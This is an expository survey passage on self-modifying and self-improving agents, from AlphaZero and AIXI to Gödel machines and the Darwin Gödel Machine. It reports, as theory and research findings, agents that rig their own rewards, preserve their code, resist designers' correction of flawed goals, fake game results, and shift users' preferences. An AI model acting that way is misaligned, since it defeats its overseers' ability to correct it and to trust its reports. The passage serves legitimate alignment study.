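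Russell and Wefald applied their theory to Othello with encouraging results, according to *Selecting Computations* (2014). Later researchers used it to choose which move to examine next at the root of a Monte Carlo tree search. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) reports that this simple change can improve results significantly.

A program that follows the theory does represent a change in itself, because it chooses computations by predicting how they will alter its estimates. This exception is small, since the program models its beliefs about the current decision and the theory doesn't require it to model its weights or its goal. The theory also assumes that computations have no outside effects beyond their cost. Branwen's imagined search, which fills the computer's memory until another program shuts down, would break that assumption.

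### Memory from one game to the next

An agent that keeps a memory can also change between games without changing its weights. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) studies agents whose training rewards the total over a series of episodes, such as the number of games won in a tournament. A chess player trained this way might try a doubtful opening in the first game to see how its opponent handles it. Even if it lost, what it learned could help it win enough extra games by the tenth to make up for the loss, and training would reinforce that choice.

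Agents don't always learn to explore, because exploring raises the reward only once an agent has learned to use what it finds, and lowers it until then. *First-Explore, then Exploit* shows that agents trained with standard methods can learn to avoid exploring, however long they train. In a simple test with several slot machines, an agent kept playing the first machine, which was better than average but not the best.

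*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) finds that an agent rewarded only for its results can learn to explore if the same task recurs often enough and the agent's memory is long enough. Exploration did not emerge when the memory was too short. In maze examples from *METTA* (2026), a memory-based agent explores widely in its first attempts and heads more directly for the goal in later ones, while two comparison agents mostly repeat similar paths.

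These agents act in ways that improve their later results by changing their own memory. This makes them much more like a player that sacrifices one game to do better in the next than AlphaZero is. It is less clear whether they predict the change, because training could also have given them a habit of exploring early.

Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that even a record of an agent's last action can improve its performance. Two agents shared one key, and they earned a joint reward only if the first to use it dropped it for the other. Several learning methods did worse than random play. One simple method did much better than random once the researchers gave each agent this record. They then made the method's learning more reliable by adding a correction for how the other agent's policy affects the joint reward. This correction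 accounts for learning, but it is part of the training rule, so the trained agent need not represent learning.

### Hidden incentives across episodes

Training can favour long-run effects even when the learner is designed to ignore them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, open with the example of a news site whose software predicts what readers will click. The software can score better by predicting more accurately, or by changing who reads the site and what they like, so that readers become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner would not come to act on it, even with unlimited training.

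They tested for hidden incentives with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the present reward, so they wanted it to defect, and on its own it almost always did.

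They then added population-based training, a method that *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) had applied to video games and machine translation, among other tasks. Many agents train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though nobody had changed the rewards or told them to care about the future.

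Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table continues their example for a few more rounds and omits any learning by the individual learners.

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 onto 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 onto 1 (no change) |
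| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 3 onto 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 3 onto 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 3 onto 2 |

Defection spreads briefly and then dies out, even though the outer loop uses only one round's reward each time. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating in the last round too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

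A longer horizon can have the same effect. When Krueger and colleagues used an outer loop that added up rewards over a set number of rounds, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. They also got cooperation without an outer loop, using Q-learning, which in this test kept an average of the reward that followed each action. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation and defection follow defection, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. The agent learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave it a favourable start, and always learned to defect otherwise.

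*Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimise, and stresses that this may not be the period one would expect. Here the obvious episode is a single round, but the outer loop favours behaviour that helps in later rounds.

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's cooperation benefits the next one to arrive. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most cases, but with ten learners and the shortest interval, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

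On a simulated news site, population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and more. Context swapping did not help. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations always changed readers. The result therefore shows that an outer loop can speed up such changes, but not how common they are in practice.

There has been little evidence since then. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) finds that different learning algorithms respond differently when something interferes with an agent's actions, which supports the broader point that the choice of algorithm matters. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposes trying the prisoner's dilemma on language models but reports no results. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so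 a model that has already been trained would first have to be given the goal, and a prompt might only get it to imitate a far-sighted person. The post recommends further training on present rewards alone instead, and treats cooperation after that training as a serious warning.

AlphaZero creates its own training data, so it has an incentive of this kind too. If every training game were a draw, a constant value output of 0 would have no prediction error. But this incentive is probably hidden, because each weight update treats the finished games as fixed, and the search looks for wins rather than for games that are easy to predict.

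An outer loop could change that. Wu, Wei and Wu (2020) added one to an AlphaZero-style Go program in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*. They trained 16 agents and regularly replaced the bottom three with copies of the top three. Their best agent won up to 74% of games against ELF OpenGo, compared with 47% for a program trained without the outer loop.

Wu and colleagues ranked the agents by tournament wins, so steering training games towards easy draws would not have helped an agent survive. An agent might still have gained from playing training games that taught it more, but all 16 agents learned from the same pool of games, so its rivals would have gained too, much as in context swapping. If each agent had instead been ranked by how well it predicted its own games, predictable play could have spread.

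### Selected for an effect or aiming at it

Each cooperating agent in the prisoner's dilemma has a policy made up of a single number that sets its probability of defecting, and the agent receives no information about the game. It therefore cannot represent the future or the outer loop, and it does not plan for the next round. It cooperates because the outer loop kept copying learners that cooperated.

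A planner might instead cooperate because it predicts that defecting now will lose it a point in the next round. If the experimenter announced that the previous move no longer affected the reward, the planner would start defecting at once, but the selected agent would not.

The planner and the selected agent would also differ if the planner cooperated only so that the outer loop would copy it. The planner would have no reason to keep cooperating once it learned that training had ended, whereas the selected agent's habit would last as long as its weights stayed fixed. An outer loop could give AlphaZero such a habit, but it could not make AlphaZero plan for its own later weights unless the designers also gave it some way to predict them.

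## Agents that can change their own policy or goals

AlphaZero cannot predict changes in itself, but theorists have worked out what an agent that could predict them would do. Most of their work starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation. AIXI plans over every computable environment instead of one game, but its standard definition leaves out changes to the agent itself.

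### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what produces the percepts. It assumes only that some computer program does, and it considers every program that could. Its next action is the aₜ that gives the largest value in

max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here aₜ, eₜ and rₜ are the action, percept and reward at the current step t, and m is the last step that AIXI plans for. The final sum runs over every program q that outputs all the percepts, past and future, when given the corresponding actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

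AIXI calculates backwards from the last step, as minimax does, and takes the maximum on its own turns. Where minimax takes the minimum over the opponent's replies, AIXI averages over the possible percepts, weighted by probability.

The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and one 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives the shorter one a probability of 80%. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives none. Under the longer program, the rewards are reversed. If AIXI plans only one step ahead, its expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so it presses left. If it then gets no reward, the shorter program no longer fits, and AIXI presses right from then on.

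*AIXIjs*, an online introduction to AIXI, points out that optimal play in chess and Go is trivial with infinite computing power. AIXI also wouldn't need to be told that it was playing chess, because it would infer the rules from its percepts.

### A program outside the world

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. AIXI's actions depend on what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Its formula maximizes over actions at each future step, which assumes that AIXI will still exist and choose in the same way.

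In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they are made of different stuff from their environment. AIXI is uncomputable, but its hypotheses include only computable environments, so none of those environments can contain AIXI.

Suppose a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI could drill into its own computer. It could consider environments in which its rewards stop after the drilling, or in which its actions no longer have any effect. It could predict some of the damage this way, but only as a change in the outside world. It could not predict that the drilling would change how it chooses or what it wants.

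Neither AlphaZero nor AIXI can model changes to itself. AlphaZero's simulator also covers only a board, whereas AIXI's environments can contain people, computers and banks, so AIXI could plan to bribe an opponent. But those environments can't contain AIXI, so a system can be as general as possible about its environment and still have no model of its own alteration.

Self-modification could help even an agent that already chooses as well as possible, because other agents may respond to its code. For example, a trading partner might pay in advance only if the agent first rewrites its code so that it has to deliver the goods. AIXI could not accept these terms, because rewriting its code is not one of its actions.

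### Agents that can be rewritten

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, gave an AIXI-like agent the ability to change its own code, which the environment could read but not alter. They asked whether different kinds of agent would accept the "Simpleton Gambit". LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes this as an offer of a larger reward than the agent could get in any other way, on the condition that it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility-maximising agent accepts because the reward is worth more than everything it gives up. If it has misunderstood the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

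The companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, changes how AIXI's formula values a future. AIXI assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, while the new formula uses the action that the agent's code at that step would choose. If rewriting the code now would leave a program that always outputs 0, the agent forecasts a future in which it always outputs 0. The agent is still not fully part of its world, because an infinitely fast machine outside the environment runs its code.

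In this second paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent, and the agent has a "delusion box" that lets it alter its observations. If its reward is part of those observations, the agent can use the box to set the reward permanently to 1. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.6 without the box will start using it by the time it is 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 71%, sure that the box exists. From then on, the main threat to its reward is losing its code. Ring and Orseau argue, without presenting a theorem, that under certain simple conditions the agent will behave exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve that code. These conditions are narrow. For example, the only other program the agent can become is a simpleton that always receives a reward of 0.

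Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reached a more reassuring result. In his framework, a policy maps the history so far to an action and the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always picks the best available pair will keep choosing itself as its successor. No other successor can be strictly better, because it would have to do better than the agent after at least one possible observation, and the agent already picks the best action and successor after every observation.

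Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy when an alternative is equally good. He also assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. This excludes the trading partner, who pays because of what is in the program.

An agent can still learn under this result. It can't recognise a better predictive model by looking ahead with its current one, so it improves its predictions using its history, which Hibbard's framework already allows. The framework doesn't include the agent's hardware. Hibbard suggests that an agent would need a model of its own implementation to judge, for example, whether to add computing power.

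Hibbard also proposes to solve the delusion box problem by calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his two examples, the agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts a variable in its environment. It can be certain of the variable on three of every four steps and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it faked its observations, it would have to guess on every step and would average 0.5, so it doesn't fake them. The examples show that this approach can work, but Hibbard offers no general proof. He notes that an agent in a fully predictable world would have no such reason to keep observing once it had learned how that world worked.

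### Three ways to judge a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of self-modification. In policy modification, each action includes both what the agent does in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. In utility modification, each action instead includes the agent's next utility function, which changes what the agent does because its later versions pursue the new goal.

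A policy chooses actions based on everything the agent has experienced, so an agent can learn and act differently without modifying its policy. On this definition, AlphaZero's training would not be self-modification even if we treated the training process and the playing system as one agent, because the combination follows the same procedure from the first game to the last.

Everitt and colleagues describe three agents that evaluate their options differently. For each agent, the value of an action is the expected utility of the next outcome plus γ times the value of what follows, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later utility count for less.

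- A hedonistic agent scores each future outcome with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes account of the policy that will really be choosing.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and scores 0.6 a step if it keeps pursuing its present goals. It can also rewrite its utility function, without penalty, so that every outcome scores 1. It would then have no reason to do anything useful, and its behaviour would score only 0.1 a step by its present goals.

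| Agent | Value it gives to carrying on | Value it gives to rewriting | Choice | Total earned by its present goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Rewrites | 1 |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Indifferent | 6 or 1 |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | Refuses | 6 |

The ignorant agent sees no difference because it expects to go on behaving as it does now, whatever it does to its utility function. It might rewrite itself by accident and lose 5 of the 6 points it expected. (Everitt and colleagues use an endless future with discounting instead of ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the totals are the same, since 1 a step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.)

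A hypothetical chess-playing system illustrates the hedonistic agent. The system is generally intelligent and plays through a text interface, submitting moves and getting back the position and a reward. Its designers expect it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it permanently set its utility to 1 by submitting a command. A hedonistic agent would submit the command, and would then only need to stop anyone from undoing it. A realistic agent would not submit it, because its later self would no longer try to win.

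Omohundro's chess robot, which resists any attempt to make it value checkers as well, reasons like a realistic agent. Suppose it expects to win 100 games of chess as it is, or 50 games of chess and 80 of checkers if it comes to value both. It refuses the change because, judged by its present goals, it would win 50 fewer games. A hedonistic agent would use its new goals to judge the result, count 130 wins, and accept. Omohundro's claim therefore depends on how the robot evaluates its future, which the goal of winning at chess does not determine.

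If AlphaZero could modify itself, it would probably be an ignorant agent, meaning one that doesn't account for how its actions change its own future behavior. Suppose its designers added to every legal move an optional instruction to scramble the network, and left the instruction's effect out of the simulator. The search would reach the same positions with or without the instruction, so it would value both versions of the move equally. Everitt and colleagues remark that agents built on the assumption that their actions can't affect themselves are typically ignorant in this sense. Such agents would include AIXI.

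### What the theorem covers

The main theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function* is that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If its first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as it keeps acting equally well.

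The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal, and the agent considers handing over to a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every possible percept a nonzero probability, so this successor has a slightly lower expected value than one that never acts badly, and an optimal policy will not choose it. The successor it chooses must therefore also be optimal, and the same argument applies at the next step.

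This improves on Hibbard's result, which needs his rule for breaking ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that without the rule, his proposition shows only that one of the optimal policies doesn't modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would rewrite it and what the rewrite would do. It also assumes that the agent's utility function does not depend directly on whether the agent rewrites itself, and that its percepts do not depend on its code. This last condition excludes the trading partner again, so an agent whose code others can read might gain by changing it. The guarantee also covers only situations that can arise under the agent's own choices, so a later policy might behave badly in a situation that the agent will never reach.

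More important, the agent in the theorem starts out optimal. It can't improve its play, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a mediocre agent would improve itself. It shows why an agent would keep its goals, which is only part of what people mean when they predict that a chess program might rewrite itself.

The theorem also does not show that the chess agent will play fairly. The agent won't change its utility function, but it might alter the program that reports the result so that it records every game as a win, as in Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

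Keeping the same goals can also be undesirable. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they built the agent to learn its goals gradually, it will want to stop learning and keep its current goals. Everitt and colleagues add that it might remove any random exploration its designers included, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

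### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is optimal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the same model but allow four kinds of imperfection. An agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, discount the future too heavily, or sometimes choose a suboptimal action.

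Only the first kind can get progressively worse through self-modification. Suppose that at the start, an agent's policy falls short of the best possible expected value by at most ε. By step t, the expected loss over the rest of its future can grow to

the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

where the second quantity is the most that any agent can earn. With γ = 0.9, that maximum is 10. If ε is 0.1, the agent starts out at most 1% of the maximum below the best policy.

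| Step | Bound on the loss if the agent can rewrite itself | Bound on the loss if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 23 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) | 0.10 |

Discounting causes the growth. Losing all reward from step 45 onwards reduces the value at step 1 by only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. The agent could therefore adopt a successor that behaves perfectly for 44 steps and is useless afterwards, and still be within 0.1 of the best policy. An agent that can't rewrite itself has to stay within 0.1 of the best policy in every situation it meets, including those at step 45. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline, so with γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the agent could lose all reward from step 6 onwards.

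The other imperfections don't accumulate, because an agent that optimises perfectly never picks a successor it judges to be worse. If its judgement is nearly right, its successors' judgement will be nearly right too. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is off by at most 0.01 a step loses at most 0.2 in utility, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. An agent whose beliefs are off by at most 0.01 in probability loses at most 1.65. When an agent has all four imperfections, its loss can grow exponentially again.

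The Go program KataGo has misjudged rings of stones, and this kind of flaw can grow. An agent that judged rewrites of itself that badly could approve a disastrous one with great confidence.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. A typical agent's mistakes might be scattered instead of falling in the most damaging places. The model also lets the agent change itself in any way at any time, and nobody can step in to correct it. The decline matters if the agent's designers use discounting only to make the calculation manageable, but not if they really care less about the distant future, since the total loss as seen from the start never exceeds ε.

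Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, because the agent would make the same kinds of mistakes when it thought about its own fallibility.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

Everitt's and Tětek's agents can rewrite themselves only through special actions built into the model. Other researchers have tried to "embed" the agent, or place it inside its environment. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a range of partially embedded designs, starting from AIXI, and looks for ways each could tamper with its own parts to get more reward.

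In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) first let the agent share the environment's storage, then let the environment do all of the agent's computation too. In the extreme version, the agent is just bits that the environment processes like any others. Wyeth and Hutter think this seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

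A less drastic approach gives the agent beliefs about its own behaviour. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues define Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts how it will act later and looks only one step ahead for a better action. They relate this to AlphaZero and MuZero, which also store the results of planning in a learned policy. AlphaZero's policy output predicts the program's own behaviour, since it predicts which moves the search will choose, but it does not predict changes to the network. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* similarly proposes agents that learn models of how they calculate future value.

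Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct change to AIXI, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that could have produced the whole sequence. The agent's own actions then become evidence about which world it is in. Suppose two programs are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance that the agent will press a red button while the other gives 10%. Once the agent presses the button, it considers the first program nine times as likely as the second. If the first program also describes a world with higher rewards, the agent has a reason to press the button even if pressing it has no effect. AIXI doesn't reason this way, because its hypotheses don't predict its actions.

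Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this design would fail. Wyeth and Hutter found that it can fail. They considered an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge on this rule, whereas AIXI would learn it from any sequence. But an adversary has to choose those actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to one solves the problem for all environments without randomness, but Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to work for random ones.

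They consider an earlier fix excellent and perhaps underappreciated. In 2015, researchers at MIRI widened the class of environments to include programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult it. An agent with access to the oracle is in this class, so its hypotheses can include itself. An ordinary program can also approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI.

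*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the oracle with self-prediction. The agent considers possible universes that include itself and how it learns, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If the true universe is among those it considers, its predictions converge on the truth even though the agent keeps changing.

Meulemans and colleagues apply the idea mainly to cooperation. When two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of reasoning, which also led joint AIXI to press the red button, is rational. Predicting one's own changes also differs from choosing them, since an agent could forecast its own learning perfectly without being able to rewrite its goals.

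Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation. They say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement. A real program might rewrite itself to think faster or search deeper in the same time, but neither change would help an agent that can already compute whatever it needs.

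## Self-improvement by proof and by trial

In Everitt and colleagues' model, a realistic agent keeps its goals when it rewrites itself, but it also knows exactly what each rewrite would do. A real program could rarely predict a better program's behavior that precisely. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, and a chess program choosing a stronger replacement is in the same position. It therefore needs some other reason to hand over the game, either a proof that the new program will do better or results from trying it.

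### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He published further versions of the design up to 2007.

The machine runs once, for a limited time, and its utility is typically the expected total reward from the present until the run ends. Its initial program has two parts that run in parallel. The first deals with the environment and can be any ordinary problem solver, such as a mediocre chess engine. The second searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the computing resources each operation uses, the utility function, the initial program itself (including the proof searcher), and whatever the designers know about the environment.

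The proof searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those it considers more probable at the start. In round i, a program with probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps. With a probability of 1/8, it gets 4 steps in round 5 and 128 in round 10. These small programs can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's current software. The machine switches to the candidate only once it has proved, for some time t₁, that

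u(switch at t₁) > u(continue at t₁)

where u is the expected utility. It then checks that t₁ has not already passed and hands over control. The candidate may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proof doesn't have to calculate either side of the inequality. If a change doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes only a moment to install, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth making without knowing how much reward the machine will earn.

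Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", but only in a limited sense. The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the present program might do later, including finding a better candidate. Suppose a new chess engine would earn the machine 2 extra points, but another month of searching would produce one that earned 5 extra points, even after accounting for the delay. The inequality is then false for the first engine, so a machine with accurate axioms cannot prove the inequality and keeps searching.

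Given the machine's axioms, utility function and original proof searcher, making a proved rewrite is therefore better than waiting for another one, though the new program may not be the best that exists. The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it could never prove any rewrite useful.

### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

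Schmidhuber also considers whether a later rewrite could undo the benefits of the first, and answers that the first must be provably useful given all the later rewrites it leads to. But if the new program will also act on proofs, the old program has to show that it can rely on proofs nobody has found yet. In a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why this is difficult. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that share its important properties. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical setting, trusting later agents means being able to prove that their conclusions will be true.

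The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a proof system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T can prove φ". The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Löb's theorem is

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

If a proof system T can prove "if T can prove S, then S is true", then T can prove S. This is surprising because it seems that a good proof system should accept that implication for every statement, including those it cannot prove.

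Suppose Old is a chess program that plays a move only if it has a proof in the proof system T that the move won't lose. New follows the same rule, also using T, but finds proofs much faster. Old's goal is to show that New will never play a losing move.

1. Old can read New's code, so it can prove that if New plays a move, T can prove that the move is safe.
2. To conclude that the move really is safe, Old needs the further step "if T can prove that this move is safe, then it is safe".
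3. Old doesn't know which moves New will play, so it needs this step for every legal move, including blunders.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove this step for a blunder, T could also prove that the blunder was safe.
5. T can also prove that the blunder loses, by working through the rest of the game. T would then contradict itself.

So if T is consistent, Old cannot use this reasoning to approve New. New may still be safe, and a person who believes T is sound has good reason to think it is. But Old cannot reach that conclusion using T alone, even though it routinely acts on T's proofs.

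Chess is finite, so if New had a fixed time limit, Old could in principle run it in every position and check each move. But Old would then have to predict all of New's choices, which it was trying to avoid. Old could instead check each of New's proofs before allowing the move. This would work, because Old can accept a particular proof without trusting T in general, but New could never move without Old's approval.

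The Gödel machine has a related limitation. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. If they are consistent and include arithmetic, the machine cannot prove their consistency.

### Weaker proof systems for each successor

One way round the problem is to give each successor a weaker proof system than its parent. T₁ consists of an ordinary system T₀ plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ can prove φ, then φ is true". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the axioms added to each system cover only proofs in the system below it, not its own.

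A chess program that uses T₃ can now approve a faster program that uses T₂. That program can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last program cannot approve any successor that acts on T₀'s proofs, so the series stops after three replacements, or after a hundred if it starts with T₁₀₀.

Besides limiting the number of replacements, this method makes one part of the agent's reasoning steadily worse, though self-improvement should make reasoning better. Each program can search faster than its parent but has fewer axioms, so there may be true statements that the parent could prove and the successor never can. The successor also can't move to a stronger proof system, even if that would be the most useful improvement available.

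In their 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares ask more generally how an agent can reason reliably about a smarter successor. They argue that it has to reason abstractly, because it can't predict its successor's actions in detail. Old should be able to conclude that New plays only moves it has proved safe, without knowing which moves those will be. Standard expected utility theory doesn't describe this kind of reasoning, because it assumes that an agent can work out all the consequences of its options, including its successor's actions.

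Fallenstein and Soares don't expect real AI systems to act entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they consider them the best available model of this abstract reasoning. They also discuss a problem with designs that make trust too easy. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. The agent shows that its successor will either press the button or leave the job to another successor that can be trusted in the same way, so it doesn't press the button itself. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses it.

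An agent could also give up certainty and reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct such agents. Armstrong did not show that they would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch some conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would do so.

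### Trying the new program out

The chess program could play a match against its replacement instead of relying on a proof. AlphaGo Zero's training used such matches, and a new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of the games.

Winning a match is evidence that a new program is stronger than the old one, but it isn't proof. If the two are equally strong and never draw, the new one will still win at least 55 games out of 100 about 18% of the time. In a match of 1,000 games, it will win at least 550 less than 0.1% of the time. But more games against the same opponent may never reveal a weakness that both programs share, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed.

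Testing also requires that failures be recoverable. A program can lose a thousand practice games and then go back to its previous version. Schmidhuber points out that a machine with a single life can't do this, because testing how well a policy works over a lifetime would use up that life. His machine is meant to replace such tests with proofs about their outcomes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with programming tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change, so an "improvement" is a change to the surrounding code, such as a better editing tool or a new way of working through a problem.

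Each round has four steps:

1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and a record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. A lower score than its parent's doesn't exclude it.

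The outer program prefers agents that score well and have few successful children. It gives each agent the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets about 0.12, so the outer program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This gives unpromising agents a chance to have better descendants. The ancestors of the best agent in one experiment included two that scored lower than their own parents.

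Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions of the method with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
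| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents used language models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are useful for comparing the versions but don't measure what coding agents can do now.

The third row, in which the starting agent edits all the later agents and never benefits from the edits, is the most relevant to self-improvement. This version still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Letting improved agents make the edits seems to have helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on it. A run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, so it is expensive to measure how much such differences vary by chance. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with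 a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The discovered changes included viewing selected lines of a file, replacing specific text instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and asking a model to choose the best. Some of these also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best discovered agent 59.5%. On Polyglot, switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly eliminated the benefit, and the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

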